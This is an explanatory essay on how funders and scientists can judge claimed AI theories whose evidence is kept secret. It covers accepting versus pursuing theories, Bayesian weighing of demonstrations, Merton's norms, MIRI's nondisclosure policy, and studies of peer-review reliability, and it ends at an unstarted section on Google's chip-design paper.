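# How to test a claimed AI theory before building on it, and when to withhold dangerous results

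## What is being claimed and what has to be decided

A claimed AI theory is an account of how to build a capable or safe AI system, announced before anyone outside the group that produced it has been able to test it. It may be a new way to train models, a mathematical result, or an argument that a certain kind of system will be safe. Funders, rival laboratories and governments then have to decide how far to believe it and how much to spend on it. The decision is hardest when the group also says that publishing the evidence would be dangerous, because outsiders need that evidence to check the claim.

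In a hypothetical case, five researchers tell a wealthy funder that they have found a new theory of learning. They say a model trained according to the theory will far outperform present models and need only a small fraction of the data. They want $500 million for a single training run on many thousands of specialised chips, during which the model would adjust its internal numbers to fit data. They assure the funder that the finished system will do no serious harm. They will not publish the theory, and they will show the funder only a short summary of results that omits the method, because they say anyone who understood the method could build something dangerous with it.

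### Two claims and three decisions

The team claims that the method will work (a capability claim) and that the resulting system will do no serious harm (a safety claim). Evidence for the capability claim may not support the safety claim. If a small model built on the theory solves hard problems, the funder learns something about the method but very little about how a much larger model would behave. Good results also make the safety claim more pressing, because a system that works can do more damage than one that doesn't.

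The refusal to publish complicates both. The team holds that the theory is safe for the team to use but dangerous for others. That could be true if the team would take some precaution that a careless builder would leave out. But then the system's safety depends on the team's conduct as well as on the theory, and the team ought to be able to tell somebody what the precaution is. The warning also assumes that the capability claim is true, because publishing a method that doesn't work wouldn't give anyone a dangerous capability. The team's alarm is therefore evidence that the team believes the claim, and it supports the claim only as far as the team's judgment is reliable.

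The funder has to decide whether to believe the theory, whether to pursue it (to spend some time and money on finding out more), and whether to build at full scale. The team has asked only for the full-scale run, as if believing the theory were enough to justify it.

### Pursuing a theory without accepting it

The funder needs the philosopher of science Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, while pursuing it means working on it because it looks promising, by stating it more exactly, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Laudan wanted to explain how scientists can rationally move to a new approach when the old one still has more successes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality*, he thought they should accept the theory with the greatest overall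 success in solving problems, and pursue the line of research that is now solving problems at the highest rate.

Chemists behaved somewhat like this long before Laudan described it. *Theory Pursuit* (Whitt, 1990) recounts that for most of the nineteenth century, many chemists spent their careers developing John Dalton's atomic theory without accepting it. The chemist Frankland used the theory but did not want to be taken for a blind believer in it.

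The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that nearly all philosophers of science now accept some version of the distinction, though not necessarily Laudan's criteria. Von Eckardt (1990), in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, criticised his rule for pursuit, using the disputed prospects of cognitive science as her main case. A plainer defect of the rule is that outsiders cannot see how fast a secret theory is solving problems.

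Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, offer a more usable test. They adopt the American philosopher Charles Peirce's idea that choosing what to work on is like investing under uncertainty, so one weighs the expected gain in knowledge against the likely cost. Analogy, rules of thumb and other reasoning too weak to justify accepting an idea can legitimately support pursuing it, partly because the decision to pursue often comes before any evidence exists. The standard is still demanding. The cheaper of two projects that promise the same gain is preferred, and an idea has to compete with every other use of the same money and people.

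Some projects look good on this test because they will teach something whatever happens. Duerr and Fischer give the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where physicists expected to learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A well-designed small test of the team's theory could also be informative either way. The $500 million run probably would not be, because a failure might be due to the theory, a programming error or poor data, and the funder might never learn which.

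Some made-up figures show how much the three decisions can differ. Suppose the theory would be worth $20 billion if correct, and the funder gives it a 1% chance. The full run then has an expected return of $200 million but costs $500 million, so the funder should refuse. Now suppose the funder could pay $1 million for a small test that reliably shows whether the theory is true. The test has a 1% chance of leading to a net gain of $19.5 billion from the full run, so it is worth about $195 million in expectation. The funder should therefore pay for the test, even if they think the theory is almost certainly wrong.

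Suppose next that testing raises the funder's confidence in the method to one half. On money alone, the full run now has an expected profit of $9.5 billion. But say that a working but unsafe system would do $1 trillion of harm, most of it to people who had no part in the decision. The expected harm then exceeds the expected profit if the chance that a working system is unsafe is above 1.9 per cent. Even odds that the method works are therefore enough to justify the run only if the funder is about 98 per cent sure that a working system would be safe.

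Duerr and Fischer themselves doubt that judgements of this kind usually reduce to a calculation, and the thresholds above are not reliable as exact numbers. But the gap between them remains under most changes to the figures, as long as the possible harm is much larger than the possible gain. A full-scale run is roughly one more experiment in pursuit of the capability claim, but it amounts to acceptance of the safety claim, because whoever starts the run is acting as if that claim were true, and other people will bear most of the harm if it is false.

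### What each kind of check can answer

In peer review, independent experts assess a piece of work, usually before a journal or conference publishes it. They look for faults in the reasoning, methods and reported evidence, mostly by reading the work rather than repeating the experiments. *Open laboratory notebooks* (2019), an article in favour of sharing work earlier, describes peer review as widely accepted but imperfect, since reviewers may miss technical flaws or be biased.

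A working simulation is a program that implements a theory at small scale. Its users write down what the theory predicts and compare that with what happens when the program runs. This shows whether the theory is definite enough to implement and whether it gets small cases right, which reading alone cannot settle. Success at small scale leaves open whether the theory holds for a system thousands of times larger.

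Reproduction and replication both mean getting a result again, but scientific fields have used the two words in conflicting ways. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) tried to standardize them. Reproduction means using the same data, code and conditions of analysis to try to get the same computed result, in many cases nearly bit for bit. It tests whether the team's computation gives what the team reported. Replication means asking the same scientific question again with newly obtained data. For a theory of learning, a separate group would normally write its own implementation to test whether the effect comes from the method or from some peculiarity of the original team's code and data.

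A reproduction can succeed even when the original experiment was mistaken, because it repeats the mistake. A failed replication is harder to interpret because, as the National Academies point out, it may expose an error, bias or fraud, or reveal a source of variation that nobody knew about, and finding out which takes time and money.

These checks also differ in how much the team would have to disclose. Reproducing the result requires the code and the data. Replicating it doesn't require the code, but does require a full description of the method, which is what the team wants to withhold. Reviewers need a manuscript, though they can read it in confidence. The team could run a simulation in front of witnesses and disclose very little, but the witnesses would then have to check that the program did what the team said.

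### Merton's norms and the cost of secrecy

Science has an old presumption against arrangements like the one the team proposes. Its best-known statement is by the sociologist Robert Merton. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) describes four norms that scientists hold to be binding on one another. Universalism means that they judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it. "Communism", in the sense of common ownership, means that findings belong to the whole community and the discoverer keeps only recognition and esteem. Disinterestedness depends more on institutional control than on private motive. Scientists have all sorts of motives, but the institution penalises them for letting those motives distort the work. Organised scepticism means that they suspend judgement on a belief until it has been scrutinised on logical and empirical grounds.

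Secrecy conflicts most directly with the norm of common ownership; Merton calls it "the antithesis of this norm". His example is Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century chemist and physicist who left important discoveries unpublished. Scientists admired Cavendish's talent but disapproved of his silence, although he had nothing to gain by it. Merton also sees a conflict between common ownership and both patents and commercial property in general, and quotes an American court's view that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public altogether.

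The damage extends to the other norms. Outsiders who cannot see the evidence cannot apply organised scepticism to it, so they fall back on the team's reputation, degrees and past successes, which under universalism they should ignore. Disinterestedness suffers too. Merton thought fraud was rare in science, and he attributed this to scrutiny by fellow experts rather than to any special honesty among scientists. He warned that the incentives to evade the norms grow when a scientist deals chiefly with laypeople. The five researchers have bypassed their peers and taken their theory straight to someone with money, so their work has largely escaped the scrutiny that Merton relied on.

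Bright and Heesen (2023), in *To be Scientific is to be Communist*, go further and tentatively suggest that what makes work scientific is that its authors offer it widely for others to scrutinise, even if it turns out to be wrong or badly done. It matters more to the funder that a secret theory, even if it is correct, hasn't been through the process that gives strangers a reason to rely on it.

Merton was describing norms, and actual conduct is looser. *Sharing in Science*, in American Scientist, reports a survey in which 68 per cent of scientists called themselves very willing to share with other academic scientists, yet 51 per cent agreed at least somewhat that scientists should keep their newest findings secret to protect their priority. About 30 per cent had withheld results from academic colleagues before publication at least once in the previous three years. AI research has strong norms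 of openness, but Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, observe that few researchers or laboratories always publish a system that others can run, and that they often leave out details needed for a straightforward replication. It is therefore not unusual for a team to withhold something, but the five researchers are unusual in withholding their whole method while asking for $500 million.

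### Danger, commercial advantage and unfinished work

Resnik's *Openness versus Secrecy in Scientific Research* (2005) lists several legitimate grounds for secrecy, including credit, intellectual property, the privacy of research subjects and national security. Three reasons for secrecy matter most for a claimed AI theory, and the funder should work out which one the team is acting on, because it may not be the one the team gives.

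The team gives danger as its reason. The risk that true information will do harm when it spreads is called an information hazard, and AI developers have invoked it before. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would not immediately release the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing possible malicious uses. Some researchers supported the decision, but others called it futile or a way of creating hype, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya. They trace such disagreements to differing beliefs about how serious the risks are, whether withholding would work if another group could soon make the same thing, and how much more dangerous later systems will be. They favour established procedures for these decisions, in part so that laboratories cannot use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves.

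That excuse would be tempting because commercial advantage is a common reason for silence. Bright and Heesen document companies withholding results to stay ahead in a race for a product, to protect a production process, or to hide findings that would make the product look bad. The last motive should worry the funder most, because it leaves a favourable summary based on selected evidence. Commercial secrecy also occurs in universities. *“Open science” meets commercial realities* (2025), a study of synthetic biologists in Australia, describes a practice it calls "sharing by not sharing", in which some scientists appeared open and met publication requirements without sharing in earnest.

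Unfinished work is the most innocent of the three reasons for secrecy. Researchers may want to find their own mistakes before others do, or fear that a rival will publish first. *Open laboratory notebooks* describes a widespread belief that findings should stay secret until a peer-reviewed journal publishes them, and argues that this tradition protects the scientist rather than the science. This secrecy should end when the work is done. But if the theory is still unfinished, the team does not yet have grounds to ask for a full-scale run.

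The reasons for secrecy also differ in what they can justify. De Ridder (2013), in *Is there Epistemic Justification for Secrecy in Science?*, concluded that some forms of secrecy can serve the pursuit of knowledge, particularly those that rest on universal moral concerns, but that secrecy for special and often commercial interests cannot. The funder can't observe the team's motives directly but can propose terms for sharing the work and see how the team responds. A team that fears misuse has little reason to refuse a confidential reading by a few trusted experts who have no stake in a rival company. A team protecting a commercial lead might accept the same readers under a contract. If the team refuses every reader, whatever the terms, the danger of publication no longer explains the refusal.

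The order of the funder's decisions matters because nobody can take back a published method or recover the cost of a finished run. Before any evidence arrives, the funder has to decide how much weight to give the bare claim. The next step is expert review, along with checks on whatever results the team will release from a model it keeps private, followed by a working simulation. It makes sense to consider the $500 million only after these steps. Each success also makes the team's warning more credible, so the funder and the team must also decide whether the theory is too dangerous to publish, who should have the authority to withhold it, and how outsiders could check a withheld result.

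## Weighing a claim whose evidence is secret

Before any review or test, the funder has only the team's word. The classic rule for such cases comes from the philosopher David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), which argues that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. The listener decides which is less likely, that the event happened or that the witness is lying or mistaken, and rejects that possibility. Hume's grounds for distrusting witnesses include their being few in number and having an interest in what they affirm, and both apply to five researchers who want $500 million.

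Hume accepted that someone who reasons this way will sometimes reject the truth. His example was an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. The reports were true, but Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, because the prince had never seen anything like freezing water and so needed very strong testimony. Similarly, the funder may be right to disbelieve the team even if the theory turns out to be correct.

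The rule needs one refinement. Richard Price, the minister who published Thomas Bayes's work on probability, objected in 1767 that people readily believe testimony about very improbable events. Readers believe a newspaper's report of a winning lottery number, although the odds against that number were enormous. They are right to, because a mistaken newspaper could have printed any of thousands of other numbers. But a breakthrough is what a mistaken or dishonest AI team would announce, so the funder has to ask how likely the team would be to say the same things if the theory were false.

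### Base rates, track records and incentives

The natural starting point is the base rate, the share of similar claims that have turned out to be true. Nobody keeps a register of secret AI theories, so the funder has to estimate the rate, and the estimate depends on which claims count as similar. If the funder includes everyone who has offered a secret route to intelligent machines, the rate is tiny. It is higher among experienced researchers who have trained large models, but there are few such cases. Doing the calculation with more than one rate is sensible because it shows whether the decision changes.

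A team's track record helps if its earlier successes resemble the present claim. A team that has repeatedly and correctly predicted how new training methods would behave has shown the skill the funder now needs to rely on. General achievements in AI are weaker evidence, because many accomplished people believe they hold an important secret, and their achievements alone do little to show which of them are right.

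A team with a false theory could be just as confident and just as unwilling to publish as a team with a true one, so the funder learns more from behaviour that would be surprising if the theory were false. For example, the team might agree to be paid only if a small model reaches a target fixed in advance. A dishonest team would probably refuse, but a sincerely mistaken team might accept, so such an offer detects dishonesty better than error.

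### What a successful demonstration is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1 in 1,000 claims of this kind is true. A true theory passes a certain demonstration 90 per cent of the time, and a false one passes 5 per cent of the time, through luck or a weakness in the test. The table starts with 100,000 claims and, after each of three demonstrations, keeps only those that passed.

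| Demonstrations passed | True theories left | False theories left | Chance that a remaining theory is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| One | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Two | 81 | about 250 | 24% |
| Three | about 73 | about 12 | 85% |

Bayes's theorem gives the same figures more directly. The starting odds are 1 to 999. Each pass multiplies them by 0.90/0.05, or 18, because a true theory is 18 times as likely to pass as a false one. After three passes the odds are 18 × 18 × 18 to 999, or about 5.8 to 1, which is a probability of 85 per cent.

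After one success, the claim is therefore still very probably false, even though the test looks accurate, because false theories far outnumbered true ones at the start. The starting figure still matters after several successes. If only 1 claim in 100,000 were true, three successes would raise the probability to about 5.5 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the demonstrations are independent, meaning a false theory that has passed once is no more likely than any other false theory to pass again. This assumption fails if the tests share a flaw. For example, if the test questions leaked into the data used to train the team's model, the model can answer from memory every time, and the funder learns almost nothing from the second and third passes. If every false theory that passed the first demonstration were certain to pass the others, the probability that the theory is true would still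 be below 2 per cent after three passes.

Even a rare flaw can make repeated demonstrations much weaker evidence. Say that 1 false theory in 100 has a flaw that lets it pass every time, and that the rest pass by luck just often enough to keep the overall rate at 5 per cent. About 1,000 of the 99,900 false theories then pass all three demonstrations, along with 73 true ones. The probability that a theory is true after three passes is about 7 per cent instead of 85, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't raise it. The funder would do better to change the test, for instance by having someone else write new questions and run the program on a different computer.

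A team can also mislead the funder by choosing which results to show. If it privately makes 20 independent attempts at the demonstration, a false theory has a 64 per cent chance of passing at least once. A funder who sees only the successful attempt should raise the probability that the theory is true from 0.1 per cent to only about 0.16 per cent. The team and the funder can prevent this by agreeing on the test and the number of attempts beforehand, and by counting the failures.

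### Evidence that leaves the method secret

The team may answer that any convincing evidence would give the method away. *Bits Of Secrets*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, calls secrets "lumpy" because it is hard to tell someone one implication of a secret without telling them the rest. In its example, a person wants to keep an associate away from a party because the associate's former partner will be there, but the obvious way to persuade the associate is to reveal the reason. A team that wants to explain why its method is dangerous has a similar problem.

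In a 2022 online conversation with the writer Ben Hoffman and others, Jessica Taylor complained that when researchers withhold ideas as dangerous, nobody can check their work, and they seem to outsiders to have produced very little. Taylor is a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend. In the discussion that followed, someone proposed three ways to give outsiders evidence of a secret without revealing it: demonstrate what it can do, have a third party assess it in confidence, or do public work that is impressive in the same way.

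A demonstration is the most direct of these, if outsiders choose the task and can rule out existing methods and hidden human help. It can still mislead, since a method that works in a small demonstration may fail at a larger scale. Rivals also learn from it that the result is possible. Even an unexplained decision can prompt them to look for a secret. A MIRI employee recalled that the American case for building the Space Shuttle didn't make sense, and that Soviet planners therefore inferred the shuttle must have a secret use and built a copy to be ready for it.

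In a confidential assessment, the assessor sees the method itself and so can answer more questions. The funder then has to trust the assessor's competence and independence, and should prefer two assessors who have not conferred, just as varied tests are better than repeated ones. In some cases, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could reduce the need for trust.

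Public work of comparable quality is the weakest of the three. It shows that the researchers are capable, but capable researchers are often wrong about their next idea. Isaac Newton published outstanding physics, but he also spent years on alchemy, mostly in private, and it came to nothing.

Another online thread had more practical advice for someone who believes they have invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work. The main suggestion was to email one person at each of up to three leading safety organisations instead of publishing. The email would give precise technical details, including the computing budget, how the system behaved during training, and its scores on named tests at a range of sizes. One suggested score was "pass@k", the chance that at least one of *k* attempts solves a programming problem.

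The reasoning was that figures like these would show the sender was not a crank, with little risk of spreading the method. If cranks followed the advice too, they would waste little of anyone's time. Figures can be invented, but an expert may notice if they don't fit together, and can ask for a test that the sender has not prepared. Another suggestion was that people who want to be believed quickly should go through social networks. That is probably realistic, but it favours people who already know the right researchers, which violates Merton's norm of universalism.

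### MIRI's policy of not disclosing research

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

The policy covered research that MIRI had begun in 2017. The research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, which means making a subject clear enough that people can think about it without talking nonsense. Among other things, the researchers wanted new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for better solutions, and hoped these would be easier to understand and align than the methods behind current machine learning. They were writing software to test their ideas, and MIRI was recruiting engineers to help.

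Soares argued that nobody could tell in advance whether this work would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought a successful theory of alignment might turn out like interval arithmetic or like probability theory, and that it could take years to find out which. Interval arithmetic is a way of calculating with upper and lower bounds, so that the user knows how large the error might be. It makes calculations more trustworthy without making them faster, and a safety result of that kind could be published freely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can.

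His other reasons had less to do with danger. MIRI's researchers reported that they held back from certain lines of thought when they expected to share the results, and that they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI also wanted to spend its time on research instead of explaining half-formed ideas. Soares doubted that these ideas would be of much use to others yet. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations.

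An outsider could not infer from MIRI's silence that it had found anything dangerous, or anything at all. If danger were the only reason for secrecy, MIRI could publish whatever it had found to be harmless. But MIRI also wanted to avoid distraction, which justifies silence about harmless work too.

Soares expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit and evaluate researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and raise money from donors who couldn't see whether the work was worth supporting. He also expected MIRI to do less to speed up other people's work and to bear the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets. He said he was describing his own thinking, not offering an argument that should convince any rational person. He admitted that, for the time being, the case for the new research rested mostly on abstract arguments, with few demonstrations to support it.

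MIRI did have some public work, such as logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. This was good evidence that MIRI could do original theoretical work. Soares described the new research as aimed at the same kind of problem, but the new approach depended much more on engineering, so logical induction was weaker evidence that it would succeed.

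A commenter on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) thought secrecy might be reasonable when asking large private donors for money, but was a poor way to raise substantial sums from the public. The commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and spending over several years. Even for projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested, MIRI could give the hours spent, the general type of project, whether it was still active, and any later effect it had had. These details would let donors see whether anybody was working on a secret idea and would make a long run of failures harder to hide, though they would not show that the idea was right.

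### Secret reasons for a forecast

In 2019, a year after the policy was announced, Taylor published an essay arguing that several pressures were leading people to expect AGI sooner than they should. She objected in particular to an AI organisation she did not name, which said that AGI was probably near and that many of its reasons had to stay secret because they would help others build it. When she described this to a colleague, he called it "a lie that can't be disproven", and she thought that was the most likely explanation.

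Her argument was about incentives. A project attracts more money if people think it will succeed soon, and the prospect of a dangerous rival is another reason to fund it. She cited Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, which cost about $400 million and which most observers regard as a failure, and the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years. Neither case involved secret evidence, but both show that a confident prediction can attract large sums and still turn out to be wrong.

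The essayist Scott Alexander replied that Taylor was using words such as "scam" for what might be honest but biased reasoning. He also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about biases towards late forecasts. Other readers pointed out that many AI researchers feared the embarrassment of another failed boom and so had a reason to sound cautious. These replies weaken Taylor's case that forecasts were too early on balance, but they don't give anyone a reason to accept a forecast whose grounds are secret, because knowing that biases run in both directions doesn't let an outsider see the evidence.

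The MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, defended some secrecy, arguing that public discussion of whether nuclear weapons were possible would once have done real harm. Likewise, someone might expect AGI soon because two existing techniques fit together well, and saying so could lead another researcher to combine them. One reply was that forecasters could still publish their probabilities and say how much of their confidence came from private technical reasons and how much from general considerations they were willing to share. Readers could then discount the private part. Another reply was that forecasters who may well be wrong should worry less about sharing their reasons, since a mistaken idea is less likely to help anyone build anything.

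A further reply described a hypothetical researcher, Alice, who is right that a subject is dangerous to discuss but cannot explain why without discussing it. If outsiders take her silence as a sign of dishonesty, she must either reveal something harmful or lose a reputation she deserves. The pressure might also affect which ideas she lets herself pursue, as Soares said it had at MIRI.

Alice can still argue from history or from hypothetical cases, and she can show her reasons to someone both she and the doubter trust. If she won't do any of these, outsiders should give her forecast little weight, though they needn't call her a liar. People can be sincere and wrong, and members of a close group can persuade one another of things an outsider would question.

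Later readers thought Taylor's scepticism about early AGI looked mistaken in hindsight. One participant in the discussion wrote six years later that she had been far too pessimistic about the practical impact of AI. But a forecast can be right for poor reasons. Since the organisation kept its reasons secret, nobody outside can judge whether it had good evidence or was lucky.

### What became of MIRI's research

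In 2018 the people who could see all of MIRI's evidence were hopeful. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon" and that some of his colleagues thought it might eventually lead to progress on every basic problem in alignment. In December 2020 he reported that the research push had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

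Anyone who took the excitement of 2018 as strong evidence would therefore have overestimated the research. This is only one case, and ambitious public research often fails too. MIRI also deserves some credit for announcing the failure, which its policy would have made easy to hide. But because most of the work was private, outsiders can't tell whether criticism would have exposed its problems sooner, and other researchers may repeat mistakes they could have read about.

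MIRI changed direction again in 2023. It had come to doubt that technical research would succeed in time, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said policy and communications would probably take priority. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than people. An organisation that wants governments to act has to give them reasons they can examine, and MIRI began to put much more effort into explaining its views to the public.

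### Funding without deference

One reader in the 2022 discussion also suggested that society might support a few people like Alice to research dangerous ideas, much as universities give professors tenure, without treating their secret conclusions as authoritative. The reader gave Yudkowsky as an example, since he had shown insight into alignment in his public writing and had then, in effect, received long-term support. A funder could think such a person likely to do useful research and still refuse to follow instructions based on hidden beliefs.

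This resembles Laudan's distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it, except that the funder pays someone else to pursue the theory. It works best when the grant is small and the researcher has done good public work on a related problem. The funder can then decide based on the public work, without having to guess the value of the secret.

Incentives are a harder problem because, as the reader who made the proposal recognised, people could lie about their private insights without being held to account. Generous funding would also attract more people who lie. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people claim a secret theory and one is right. Supporting them all for a year at $200,000 each costs $200 million for one true theory. If the money attracts another 9,000 people who are all wrong, the cost rises to $2 billion. A funder can limit this cost by requiring public work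 or a confidential assessment first and reviewing each grant after a fixed period, but such grants are much less secure than tenure.

A grant also often raises the recipient's standing. Journalists and officials may assume that a well-funded researcher has convinced someone who saw the evidence, even if the funder saw none. The proposal depends on people keeping support separate from trust, and its author conceded that this goes against ordinary intuitions about status. Funders could help by saying what evidence, if any, they examined.

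Refusing to defer to someone with secret evidence does the most harm when the secret is a true warning. If Alice knows that an experiment is dangerous and everyone ignores her, the result could be disastrous. A serious warning can therefore justify a minor precaution even on weak evidence, such as delaying the experiment while a trusted expert hears her reasons. A major or irreversible step would need much stronger evidence, particularly if it benefits the person giving the warning.

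The funder could reasonably pay the five researchers' salaries for a year and hire an outside assessor on these terms, if the team's public record were good enough. It could not reasonably pay for the $500 million run on those terms, because starting the run would mean accepting the safety claim on the team's word.

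## What peer review can establish

An outside assessor reading the team's work would do roughly what a peer reviewer does. A reviewer of an AI paper reads the argument, judges whether the authors compared their method fairly with earlier ones, and often asks for more experiments. Few reviewers could afford to retrain a large model to check the results themselves.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reprints the review form for the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The form asked unpaid reviewers to assess a paper's originality, quality, clarity and significance, score it from 1 to 10, and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Reviewers who chose 3, "fairly confident", also declared that they had not carefully checked the mathematics and other details, and only those who chose 5 declared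 that they had. The form did not ask whether reviewers had run any code.

Reviewers also have little time for each paper. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis of biomedical journals, includes an experiment at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) in which reviewers spent a little under two hours on each manuscript.

### Two committees for the same papers

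In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with only 22 in common, so about half the list of accepted papers would have changed with different reviewers.

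In the 2021 experiment, two committees reviewed the same 882 papers without knowing about the experiment. They disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 per cent. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. Only 15 per cent of rejected papers would have been accepted on a second attempt. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

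Many of these disagreements were over borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues later asked the senior committee members involved, who said in 48 per cent of their answers that the paper could have gone either way. In other cases one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because they considered them fatally flawed. The measured disagreement may be somewhat too high, because some authors replied only to the reviewers who had given them higher scores.

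After correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. They also checked how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and a mistaken paper can be influential.

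Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence note that committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. To find out how often reviewers miss errors, someone has to give them papers whose errors are already known.

### How many errors reviewers find

*Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, describes a test the BMJ ran on more than 600 of its reviewers. The researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and reviewers found, on average, between 2.6 and 3 of the major ones. The papers reported randomised medical trials, so the figure may not carry over to AI. But trial reports follow a fairly standard form, and there is no obvious reason to expect reviewers to do better with an unfamiliar theory of learning.

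Training reviewers doesn't seem to help much. The meta-analysis pooled four randomised trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no clear effect on review quality. Telling reviewers exactly what to look for is more promising. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 researchers who had never reviewed a trial each assessed one manuscript with an online checklist. On average, they correctly judged 6.4 of nine points about how completely the trial was reported, against 5.0 for the journals' usual reviewers. With such a checklist, reviewers check whether information is present, which is easier than checking whether it is true.

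For AI papers, the best evidence comes from counting the errors that remain after review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from the conferences NeurIPS and ICLR and the journal TMLR. One copy of the model looked for mistakes with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas, invalid steps in proofs and miscalculations, and a second copy tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24 and 36 per cent of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect the results or their interpretation. One paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it held about 0.3 million.

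To test the checker's accuracy, the researchers examined 316 of its reports by hand and confirmed 263, or 83 per cent. They also planted 90 mistakes in five of their own papers, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, the true average would be about 6.5 mistakes per paper. This estimate is rough because the researchers were judging their own system and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

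The average number of mistakes the checker found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer papers don't fully explain the rise, because the average also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. But the checker didn't assess experimental design, so a paper with no mistakes counted could still report a score inflated by leaked test questions.

### Too many papers for human reviewers

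Bianchi and colleagues report that submissions to ICLR grew from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026. Language models make both papers and reviews quicker to write, though these totals don't show how many of the papers models wrote. One response is to use models openly in reviewing. *FLAWS* (2025), which introduces a test of how well models find errors in papers, notes that the AI conference AAAI added machine-written reviews to the human ones for its 2026 meeting.

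*FLAWS* cites an earlier study of 13 papers in which GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked only to review each paper, but did better when asked specifically to find errors. A reviewer who pastes a manuscript into a chatbot and asks for a review may therefore get a fluent report that misses the main problem.

Newer systems find far more. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. A team that reports only its best results also leaves information out, so these tools may be weakest at catching selective reporting, which the funder has most reason to fear. Litvak did not count false alarms,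 so we don't know how much work a human would need to do to sort through the reports.

Conferences could use such tools for routine checks, leaving human reviewers more time to judge whether the experiments support the claim. But authors can run the same tools before submitting, and will presumably fix whatever the tools find. The errors that reach the conference would then increasingly be ones the tools cannot detect.

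### The review of DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model called R1 in January 2025, along with its weights, the numbers others need to run it. DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason, largely by giving it problems and rewarding correct answers. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper on the work in September. R1 appears to be the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

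In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek described the model in less human terms and added safety information and technical details, including the kinds of data used for training. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports that DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine the models to see whether the results held up, which is rare for an AI company. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, welcomed the precedent because without such openness it is hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks.

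The review left some questions open. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* praises the technical work but complains that the paper still does not say where the data came from or how DeepSeek collected it. The critique also says that the safety tests were thorough but static, so they could not show what would happen when malicious users tried new attacks.

Reviewers got DeepSeek to disclose more, which made its claims about R1 easier to evaluate. But much of the evidence that R1 worked came from the model itself, which outsiders had been able to run for months before the paper appeared.

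### The dispute over Google's chip-design paper

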